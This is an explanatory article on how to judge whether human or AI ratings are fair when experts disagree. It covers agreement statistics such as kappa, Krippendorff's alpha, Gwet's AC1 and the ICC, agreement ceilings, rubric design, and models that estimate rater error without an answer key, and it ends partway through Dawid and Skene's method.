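# Judging the raters: how to tell whether human or AI ratings are fair when experts disagree

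## What makes a rating fair when experts disagree

Teachers score essays, referees score papers, and language models now score the answers of other language models. Much of this scoring has no answer key, and the people best placed to write one disagree with each other. Educators, program evaluators, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all studied how to judge scores in that situation.

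Suppose someone argues that the state should use public-housing quotas, and relocation if the quotas fail, to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions. A critic replies in four sentences that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override this right even for the sake of equality. Two philosophers score the critique from 0 (no real problem for the argument) to 1 (a refutation). One gives it 0.2 and the other 0.8. The critic complains, and a third philosopher has to decide whether either score was unfair.

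The numbers are only a little more extreme than the real ones. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives four experts' scores for this argument and critique: 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The gap was still large after two long meetings about this and other critiques.

The critique is the *item*, the thing being rated. Anyone who gives it a score or label is a *rater*, and a language model in that role is an *AI judge*. Raters follow a *rubric*, the written instructions that define each score, and many also write a *justification*, their reasons for the score. The third philosopher is an *assessor*, who carries out a *second-order review* by evaluating a rating instead of the critique. The assessor doesn't have the correct score. Studies of raters usually substitute a *reference rating*, which may come from a senior expert, a discussion or an average.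 They treat it as correct when they grade other ratings, although it may be wrong.

### Five properties that people run together

*Agreement* means other raters give the item the same score. *Reliability* means the rater would give the same score if they saw the item afresh. *Validity* means the score tracks the intended quality. *Freedom from bias* means things that should not matter, such as the author's name, do not affect the score. *Defensibility* means a competent rater could reach this score by applying the rubric to the item's content.

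Agreement gets most of the attention because it is easy to measure with two raters and a formula. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on data labelling and interviewed ten researchers with experience of such projects. Most of the interviewees who managed raters calculated agreement and tried to increase it, though they admitted that high agreement does not imply correctness. If everyone on a panel rating a criticism skips the paragraph where the original argument answers it, they can all agree on a score that is too high. Agreement does not guarantee reliability either. Two teachers who mark an essay straight after a run of dreadful ones may both be generous, and both may give it a lower mark a week later. Researchers rarely check for this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics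 archive, of which 56 reported whether raters gave the same answers a second time.

A rater can also be perfectly reliable and still useless. An AI judge that scores every critique 0.5 never contradicts itself and shows no favouritism. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading and tests for milder cases. Seven AI judges had to say whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only wording or layout, while others changed the substance, for instance by turning "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators confirmed which edits altered the correct verdict. With cut-offs set to let at least 90% of the harmless edits pass, the judges correctly kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that called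 for a change.

Ratings can be valid without agreement or consistency. One rater in five may be the only one to notice that a critique misquotes its target and to score it accordingly. Another rater's scores may scatter around the right value, so that any single score is a poor guide but the average of twenty is a good one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out the usual vocabulary for AI judges, in which random scatter is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity. Bias is then one kind of invalidity, but it deserves its own name because an assessor can test for it without knowing the right score, by putting another author's name on the critique and seeing whether the score changes. Passing that test proves little, since a rater who scores at random would pass too. A rater can also fail it and still be largely valid, as when a referee ranks papers well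 but adds a little for famous names.

Even careful researchers blur these terms. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students and three AI judges score how thoroughly OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reasoned through free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Chance-corrected agreement, which subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students, where 1 is perfect. Each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average scores, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are reliable but not valid.

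Both parts of that claim seem too strong. The 0.41 measures agreement among three different models, so it doesn't show whether any of them would repeat its own scores. The students' average is also an unreliable reference if their agreement with each other barely beat chance. That low figure is partly an artefact, because nearly all scores were near the top of the scale, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The results do suggest that the judges have something in common that the students lack, but the correlations can't show whether it is a blind spot or an insight.

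Judging whether a rating is defensible avoids part of this difficulty because it requires no reference rating. Harvey and colleagues point out that anyone can reject the label "strawberry" for a photo of a tree without knowing the tree's species. An assessor can likewise rule out scores without knowing the right one, which usually leaves a range of defensible scores. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls it "rating indeterminacy" when a single rater would accept more than one rating as correct. The paper recommends asking raters for every answer that could reasonably apply, which comes close to asking each of them for the defensible range.

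A defensible score can still be a bad one. If a rubric awards essay points for each source cited, a rater who follows it faithfully will produce defensible scores that reveal little about the essays' quality. A rater who ignored the rubric and scored the essays on their merits would produce valid scores that couldn't be defended. A rater can also be biased while staying within the defensible range. Suppose any score from 0.35 to 0.55 is defensible for a certain kind of critique, and a rater gives friends 0.55 and strangers 0.35. Each score is defensible on its own, so an assessor will miss the bias unless they compare the scores.

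For the critic with the complaint, a rating is fair mainly if it is defensible and free from bias, whether or not raters agree. Validity matters more than either of these, but it depends on the rubric's writer as well as the rater.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Two competent people can rate the same item 0.2 and 0.8 for several reasons, only some of which involve a mistake. A *rater error* is a rating that the rater would withdraw if shown what they had missed or misread. *Legitimate variation* is the disagreement that remains after errors are removed, because the rubric or the item allows more than one defensible rating.

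| Source | How it could produce 0.2 and 0.8 | Is a rating unfair? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | One rater missed that the argument promises compensation to the households it would move | Yes, if the point affects the score |
| Different readings of the item | One takes the critic to say that free choice always outweighs equality, the other that the argument forgot to weigh it | Only if the text rules that reading out |
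| Different readings of the rubric | One thinks a high score requires a worked-out objection, the other that naming the right problem is enough | Only if the rubric is clear on the point |
| Severity, a steady tendency to score low or high | One rater gives nearly everything less than the other does | Not alone, but it is unfair to compare authors who had different raters |
| Different values | One rater cares more about free choice than about equality | Only if the rubric told raters to set this aside |
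| No single right score | The critique names a serious problem and gives no support for it, and nothing fixes how to trade these off | No |

In the real housing case, the experts disagreed about whether the argument had already accounted for the objection. Anyone who proposes compulsory relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices, so a critic who merely says so may have added nothing. Or the critic may have identified the very drawback that the argument left out. The experts read the item differently, and both readings look defensible. Cooper and colleagues found that their largest initial disagreements were mostly about how to read the text and how much detail a critique must supply, though some were about substance.

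Raters can also disagree because the rubric is unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of labelling "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". The correct label is "place" if the instructions go by the name's usual meaning, and "organisation" if they go by its meaning in the sentence, where it refers to a government. If the instructions don't specify which meaning to use, neither label is a mistake. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend retraining or removing raters who ignore the instructions, but rewriting instructions that leave the answer open. They cite research on managers who assumed that low agreement meant carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when such widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear.

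The AI judges in the legal study differed in severity. On a five-point scale for conciseness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored on average 0.54 below the students and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.44 above them, a gap of almost a point. Both still ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. So a strict rater doesn't harm a ranking as long as the same rater scores everything. When a strict rater and a lenient one split the scoring, an author's rank depends on which of them they happen to get.

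Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made an error, and sometimes because more than one answer is valid. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three experts labelled what potentially toxic English Reddit comments imply, then sorted their own disagreements on 47 of the comments. All three had initially given the same answer on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. When they corrected their errors and also counted it as agreement if they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, the figure rose to at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they disagreed but recognised that the other answer rested on a valid understanding of the comment. Incompatible answers accounted for 9% or less.

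That is encouraging for the idea of defensibility, but the sample is small and covers only comments on which the three had already agreed at the earlier steps, including whether the comment was toxic. They also classified their own disputes with colleagues, so they probably found the colleagues' answers more reasonable than an outsider would have.

### Why a majority vote does not settle it

The third philosopher could ask six more colleagues and side with the majority. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

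Agreement among AI judges can be weak evidence that a rating is right, because the judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges from seven model families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference rating for each pair was the majority label from 100 people. If the judges had erred independently, their majority vote would have matched the reference about 94% of the time. It matched 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge matched 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges built on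 freely downloadable models. Their unanimous verdict was worth about 3.5 independent ones, and choosing judges from different model families did not eliminate the shared errors.

In Kohli's experiment, a judge's answer was "wrong" if it differed from the one most of the 100 people gave, so the reference rating was itself a majority vote. A third of the items came from those that divided the people most, and some of the "wrong" answers the judges shared on those items may be defensible. This further weakens the case for voting, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a right answer. Where the disagreement is legitimate variation, a five-to-two vote shows which reading is more popular on this panel, and the two dissenters have done nothing unfair. A lone dissent is a good reason to check for an oversight, but the assessor still has to do the checking, since the majority may have made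 the oversight.

### Who judges the assessor

The third philosopher is also a rater, because he or she is rating the other two philosophers' scores. The critic can ask who checked that rating, and then who checked the checker. This is called the regress problem, and it arises for anyone who judges raters.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how a layperson can choose between rival authorities, helps explain why it is hard to avoid judging raters by one's own views. He uses the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists appraise each other. A scientist either compares a colleague's opinions with her own, or relies on third parties whose opinions she has already compared with her own. Either way, she starts from her own beliefs about the subject. Likewise, an assessor who thinks little of appeals to free choice will tend to find a rating of 0.2 sensible and one of 0.8 careless.

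A layperson cannot judge the disputed question directly. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, an assessor can check whether a rater read an argument about free choice to the end, or would give it the same score next month, without having a view on free choice. These checks are limited, because deciding whether an overlooked sentence matters takes someone who understands the argument, and that person has opinions about it.

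Program evaluators have had a name for all this for half a century. Michael Scriven coined "meta-evaluation" in a report to the Urban Institute, which had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and found that it could not compare them, and he published his first article on the idea in 1969. (In AI research the word now often has the narrower sense of checking whether an AI judge gives valid ratings.)

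Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, denies that the regress is infinite. One reason he gives is that the money runs out. A $100,000 program might get a $10,000 evaluation, a $1,000 meta-evaluation, and then a further check for the price of a good dinner. This explains why people stop checking but hardly justifies stopping. His better reason is that evaluator and meta-evaluator evaluate each other, so the two philosophers can reply to the third and show what he or she has misread. This also fits his advice to choose a "smart enemy" over a friend as meta-evaluator, since an enemy is more motivated to find fault and probably starts from different assumptions.

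An assessor can draw on these kinds of evidence:

- agreement statistics, which measure how often raters match beyond what luck would produce
- statistical models that estimate each rater's errors from the pattern of scores, without an answer key
- controlled tests that repeat an item, change something irrelevant in it or plant a flaw
- second-order reviews, in which qualified people rate the ratings
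- the raters' justifications, which an assessor can check against the item and the rubric
- adjudication, where second markers, panels and appeals turn conflicting ratings into a final one
- later outcomes, when events eventually show which rater was closer

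## Agreement statistics and how they mislead

Agreement is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to collect, but the result depends heavily on the formula. For the same ratings, one accepted statistic can be 0.3 and another 0.9.

### Five ways to measure agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It includes matches that happen by chance, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that raters who guess will match half the time with two equally common labels and a third of the time with three. Percent agreement is also nearly useless for fine-grained scores. The four experts who scored the housing critique gave four different numbers, so their percent agreement is zero, and it would still be zero if those four different numbers had all been within 0.03 of each other.

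*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck when two raters sort items into categories:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used the labels at their usual rates but ignored the items. If both say "yes" to 70% of items, Pₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

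*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, every mismatch usually counts as 1. For scores, researchers usually square the difference, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.70 counts 130 times as much as the gap between 0.40 and 0.45. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits projects where no rater scores every item.

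*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item, which isn't quite right. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label rates, while alpha pools them, so alpha is lower than kappa when the raters' rates differ. If one rater says "yes" to 90% of items, the other says it to 50%, and they agree on half the items, kappa is 0 and alpha is about −0.19. An assessor who worries that some raters are more severe than others should probably prefer alpha for this reason.

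*Gwet's AC1*, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different correction for chance. For yes/no labels:

AC1 = (Pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of "yes" labels, averaged over the two raters. A variant called AC2 handles ordered scales.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, measures agreement between raters on numerical scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as an overall average plus the effect of the item, the rater's severity and a leftover error. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. Some versions count differences in severity as disagreement, and others ignore them. If one rater gives three critiques 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and another gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ICC is 1 when severity is ignored and 0.67 when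 it is counted.

Agreement statistics also have separate versions for a single rater and for a panel's average, and the two can give different impressions of the same raters. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for individual annotators' grades and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel averages. The lower number is the relevant one for an author graded by one of those annotators.

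| Statistic | Data it suits | Main trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | A few unordered labels | Includes lucky matches |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels (ordered ones if weighted) | Drops when one label dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels or scores, any number of raters, missing ratings | Drops when one label dominates, and depends on the measure of disagreement |
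| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels (AC2 for ordered ones) | Can be high for raters who ignore the items |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Drops when the items are much alike |

The choice of agreement statistic can decide which AI judge a company uses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared several models with human raters at Bloomberg, using a four-point scale for legal search results and answers. GPT-4o matched the humans exactly 56% of the time. Its kappa was 0.35, its alpha 0.70 and one version of its AC2 0.78. Unweighted kappa counts a 3 where the human gave a 4 as a complete disagreement, which probably explains much of the gap. The order of two weaker judges also depended on the statistic. Claude 3 Opus had a higher alpha than Llama 2 (0.43 against 0.32), but Llama 2 ranked items slightly more like the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.68 against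 0.64).

### When one label dominates

Suppose two philosophers, A and B, decide whether each of 100 critiques is relevant to the argument it criticises. In a lopsided batch, nearly all the critiques look relevant:

| Lopsided batch | B says yes | B says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A says yes | 90 | 4 |
| A says no | 4 | 2 |

In a balanced batch, about half do:

| Balanced batch | B says yes | B says no |
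| --- | --- | --- |
| A says yes | 46 | 4 |
| A says no | 4 | 46 |

The philosophers agree on 92% of the critiques in both batches. In the balanced batch each says "yes" half the time, so Pₑ and γ are both 0.5, and kappa and AC1 are both 0.84. In the lopsided batch each says "yes" 94% of the time. Pₑ is then 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. But γ is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is about 0.91. Alpha is close to kappa in both batches.

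The same two philosophers could have produced both tables. Suppose every critique has a correct label, and each philosopher independently mislabels 4.2% of critiques, whichever label is correct. The expected counts match the balanced batch if 50 of the 100 critiques are relevant, and the lopsided batch if 98 are. Kappa falls from 0.84 in the balanced batch to 0.29 in the lopsided one although the philosophers are equally accurate in both, which seems like a good reason to distrust kappa.

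But these ratings would be a poor way to throw out irrelevant critiques. The lopsided batch has 98 relevant critiques and two irrelevant ones, and each philosopher says "no" six times. About four of those are mistakes, because each philosopher wrongly rejects 4.2% of the relevant critiques. Someone who discarded every critique that one philosopher rejected would therefore lose about two good ones for every bad one. AC1 is closer to how often these raters are right, and kappa is closer to how well their ratings separate the relevant critiques in this batch from the irrelevant ones.

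Neither number shows that the raters are good. The 4.2% error rate was an assumption, and the four counts would be the same even if many of the 90 "yes" labels the raters agreed on were wrong.

Kappa can also shift a lot with a change to one item when nearly all the labels are the same. If the philosophers had agreed on one "no" instead of two, and on 91 "yes" labels, kappa would be 0.16. With three shared "no" labels and 89 shared "yes" labels, it would be 0.39. James recommends reporting a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, with every agreement statistic, and it matters most in cases like this.

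#### The case for AC1 and the case against

Gwet (2002), in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, set out kappa's limitations. For his alternative, he assumes that raters are certain about some items and flip a coin on others, so chance agreement arises only where someone flipped a coin. Nobody can observe how often that happens, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when one label dominates. Coin flips match half the time, so chance agreement is γ = 2π(1 − π). In the lopsided batch, this seems fairer than a chance correction of 89%, since the philosophers presumably read the critiques and found most of them easy.

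In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

Zec and colleagues' data support kappa more than the researchers acknowledge. One evaluator found four community trials, another found six, and the third found none. Since all three agreed on 84% of the trials, the first two can have had only one community trial in common. Each evaluator would therefore give a reader a different list of community trials. On another question, about the trials' design, AC1 was 0.78, even though the researchers say the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

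The general objection to AC1, made by Vach and Gerke (2023) in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, is that it rises as one label becomes more dominant, even if the level of agreement stays the same. It should fall, because raters are then more likely to agree by chance. Suppose two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items. The lowest possible agreement is 80%, which occurs when they never both say "no" to the same item. Kappa is then −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

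AC1 relies on the weak assumption that lopsided labels are a sign that nobody guessed. A bored rater who clicks "yes" on everything produces the most lopsided labels possible. If the two philosophers had not read the critiques and had each said "yes" to a random 94% of them, they would have agreed about 89% of the time. Their AC1 would have been 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 they got by reading them.

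In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 on some sets of items where one annotator chose the more common label every time. The paper calls kappa "heavily deflated", but zero seems right for a rater whose labels don't distinguish one item from another. The annotator may have been careless, or every item may have deserved that label, and the agreement table can't show which.

Some researchers now leave kappa out when labels are skewed, as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does, but this can mislead readers. In *MATCH*, Raimondi, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 22 experts judge whether topic labels fitted 110 scientific articles. Pairs of experts agreed on 76% of the labels, with an AC1 of 0.66, which together imply a kappa of roughly 0.2. The researchers had a reason to leave kappa out, since the experts accepted most of the labels, but a reader who sees only the 0.66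 will think the experts are better at picking out bad labels than the data justify.

The simplest remedy is to publish the table of counts, so that anyone can calculate these statistics. It also helps to report agreement on each label separately. In the lopsided batch, B matched 90 of A's 94 "yes" labels but only two of A's six "no" labels, and those figures are easier to interpret than either 0.29 or 0.91.

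### Where "fair" and "substantial" come from

Papers often translate kappa into words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. That scale labels a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa so that they could discuss an example in consistent terms. In the example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans had used patients' records to judge how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. Landis and Koch called the divisions between the labels "clearly arbitrary", and their example illustrates this. Their counts give a kappa of 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients, which is "fair", but a single different diagnosis out of 149 could have made it "slight".

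The boundaries divide the range from 0 to 1 into fifths, without regard to what happens if the ratings are wrong. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text, points out that what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.5 might be enough for feedback on a draft essay but not for deciding who gets a degree. The labels also ignore the mix of items, so the two philosophers' agreement would be "almost perfect" on the balanced batch and only "fair" on the lopsided one, even with the same accuracy in both.

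Many researchers apply the labels to AC1 too. Vach and Gerke trace the habit to Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-authored. AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher, so switching from kappa to AC1 can change the label for the same ratings from "fair" to "almost perfect".

### The agreement ceiling

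Researchers often test an AI judge by correlating its scores with human ones. A correlation of 0.6 can be better than it sounds, because human scores contain noise that no judge could predict. The *agreement ceiling* is the agreement score a perfect rater could expect against noisy reference ratings.

Suppose each rater's score is the item's true quality plus an error. The errors are unrelated to quality and to the other raters' errors, and all the raters are equally noisy. Write V for the variance (a measure of spread) of true quality and E for the variance of the errors. Two raters have only true quality in common, so the correlation between them is

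r = V / (V + E)

A perfect judge's scores equal the true quality. A correlation is the variance that two sets of scores share, divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). For the perfect judge and one rater this is

V / (√V × √(V + E)) = √(V / (V + E)) = √r

If two raters correlate at 0.5, a perfect judge will correlate at 0.71 with either of them. This is higher than 0.5 because only one of the two sets of ratings being compared is noisy. A judge that makes mistakes unrelated to the raters' will correlate with them at less than 0.71.

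Averaging the ratings of n raters reduces the error variance to E/n, and the ceiling becomes √(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)). For four raters and an r of 0.5, the ceiling is √0.8, or about 0.89.

Ceilings can be much lower than this. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used people's ratings of how safe places looked in images, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. The ceiling was about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.78 with ten. With the ratings the study collected, it was 0.74, and the model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.26. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the model's shortfall from a perfect correlation, but not most of it.

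A ceiling can be much higher than the level a human rater reaches. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters of spoken fluency was stable enough to put the ceiling at 0.99, but a typical trained rater correlated with that average at only 0.62. Ceilings also differ between comparisons, so it is misleading to compare how well a judge correlates with a panel average and how well two individual people correlate with each other, as *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) does.

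The √r ceiling assumes that raters are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. If one rater is noisier, a perfect judge can correlate above √r with the less noisy rater and below it with the other. The assumption of independent errors matters more, because raters often share a bias. Suppose that 30% of the variation in each rater's scores comes from quality, 20% from a shared liking for long critiques, and 50% from independent error. The raters correlate at 0.5, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.71. But a perfect judge of quality would reach only √0.3, or 0.55. A judge that also shared the raters' liking for length would reach 0.71, higher than any unbiased judge could.

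A judge can exceed the 0.71 ceiling by sharing the tastes of the rater who supplies the reference ratings. Suppose half the variation in each of two raters' scores comes from quality, and another 20% of the first rater's comes from her preference for length, which the second rater doesn't share. Their scores still correlate at 0.5. A judge that rewards quality and length exactly as the first rater does will correlate with her at √0.7, or 0.84. Developers who tune an AI judge on one person's past scores could easily produce such a judge. A result above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check for a shared bias (or a small sample) before concluding that the judge is excellent.

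### Changing the question changes the agreement

The design of a rating form can change how much raters agree. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions, such as 4.2 out of 5 for 84 out of 100, so the scales differed in little but the numbers on them. The ICC between the students' average and the AI judges' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

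Those gaps are small, and they don't establish that 0–5 is best for everything. The items came from six benchmarks (standard test sets), with 25 items from each. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for open-ended chat answers, and on 0–100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. The full benchmarks gave stronger evidence that AI judges often score inconsistently when the scale changes. For example, a chat answer that gets 4 out of 5 won't reliably get 80 out of 100. After Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common range, the average ICC between a judge's own scores on the three scales was 0.96 for moral dilemmas but 0.74 for chat answers.

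The study also shows an effect like that of the lopsided batch in numerical ratings. On the 0–5 scale, the students' and AI judges' averages differed by about 10% of the scale for both sentence similarity and summaries of news articles. Yet the ICC was 0.91 for sentence similarity and 0.58 for the summaries, probably because the summaries varied less in quality, so the same gap obscured more of the differences between them. Pooling unlike items makes reliability look higher. The reliability of the AI judges' average was 0.944 across all 150 items but 0.573 for the summaries alone.

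In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) varied how much text raters judged at once. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. A doctor wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 wrote the rest. The physicians rated either the whole answer or up to six of its sentences, one at a time. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks.

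Rating single sentences raised agreement about correctness from 0.74 to 0.90, but lowered agreement about relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. A doctor can check a claim about a drug on its own, but the relevance of a sentence depends on the sentences around it. Agreement about risks was low either way. Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because raters have to work out what an answer should have mentioned.

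The 0.90 needs some care because it is Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance as if all labels were equally likely and so makes no adjustment when one dominates. With three labels, 0.90 corresponds to raw agreement of about 93%, and the physicians judged nearly all the sentences correct. Some of the improvement may come from splitting answers into many easy items.

Even so, the sentence ratings may have been fairer. Doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated whole answers and 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues think the physicians rating whole answers penalised the doctors for being brief. But they acknowledge that physicians rating individual sentences may miss errors that arise only when sentences are combined. For example, an answer could give a safe dose in one sentence and a safe frequency in another, but the two together could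 be an overdose.

A change to a rubric can raise agreement and lower validity. The easiest way to make raters agree is to drop the parts of the question they find hard, and those may be the parts that matter. A rubric for critiques could replace "How far does this critique undermine the argument?" with "Does this critique quote the argument?" Raters would agree almost perfectly, but a critique that quoted a sentence and misunderstood it would pass. Merging points on a scale can have a similar effect. Bologna and colleagues merged "agree" with "partially agree" because the distinction seemed to add only noise. They may be right in this case, but merging points loses information when the distinction reflects a real difference in quality.

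A rubric can raise agreement between raters while making their scores track quality much less closely. Suppose that 30% of the variation in critiques' quality comes from how clearly they are written, and the rest from how strong their objections are, which is unrelated to clarity and harder to judge. Raters who score overall quality correlate with each other at 0.5, so their scores correlate with true quality at √0.5, or 0.71. If they switch to a rubric that covers only clarity, they correlate with each other at 0.9, but their scores correlate with true quality at only √0.3 × √0.9, or 0.52.

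## Models that estimate each rater's errors without an answer key

With three or more raters, the pattern of agreement can often show which of them is wrong, but with only two, no agreement statistic can. Two accurate raters agree often because both usually find the right answer, while a careless rater agrees less with everyone. If a rater agrees fairly well with two colleagues who agree less well with each other, that rater is probably the best of the three.

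### Finding the best of three raters

Suppose three philosophers label a large batch of critiques as relevant (+1) or irrelevant (−1). Every critique has a correct label that nobody knows, and each philosopher is as likely to mislabel a relevant critique as an irrelevant one. A rater's *skill* is twice their accuracy minus one, so a perfect rater has a skill of 1 and a rater who guesses at random has a skill of 0.

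Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show how to work out each rater's skill from the labels alone. Multiply two raters' labels for the same critique, which gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Each label is the correct label times +1 if the rater is right, or times −1 if the rater is wrong. The correct label therefore appears twice in the product and cancels out, because its square is 1 either way. That leaves a +1 or −1 for each rater. For a rater who is right 90% of the time, this number averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the rater's skill. If the two raters err independently, the average product is the product of their skills:

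average of (label₁ × label₂) = skill₁ × skill₂

Say the philosophers' labels give these results:

| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third removes the other raters' skills:

skill₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

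Rater 1's skill is 0.8, so their accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives rater 2 a skill of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8, and rater 3 a skill of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.7.

Two raters would not be enough, because a product of 0.48 fits skills of 0.8 and 0.6 but also fits a perfect rater and one with a skill of 0.48. Even with three raters, the products would be the same if everyone were wrong as often as these raters are right, so Bonald and Combes assume that raters are better than chance on average. The method also needs a lot of data. With 100 critiques, luck could easily change the 0.24 to 0.15 or 0.33, and the formula would then give rater 1 an accuracy above 100% or of only 84%.

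Lopsided labels make this worse. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, allow for raters who make more errors on one label than on the other. They use covariances, which subtract each rater's average label before multiplying, and they measure accuracy separately on each label and average the two. Lopsided labels don't change the ranking of raters, but they shrink every covariance by the same factor, 1 − b², where b is the difference between the two labels' true shares. If 98 of 100 critiques are relevant, b is 0.96 and the covariances shrink by 92%, so random noise easily obscures them.

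### Dawid and Skene's model

The best-known model of this kind is older and more general. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate the errors in patients' records when nobody knew the patients' true answers. It works with any number of labels and has three unknowns: the true label of each item, how common each label is, and a table of error rates for each rater. One rater's table might show that she labels 95% of relevant critiques correctly but only 60% of irrelevant ones.

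Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the probable labels. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, count how often each rater departs from them, and fill in the tables. Count how common each label is too.
3. For each item and each possible label, multiply the label's frequency by the chance, according to the tables, that each rater would respond as they did. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
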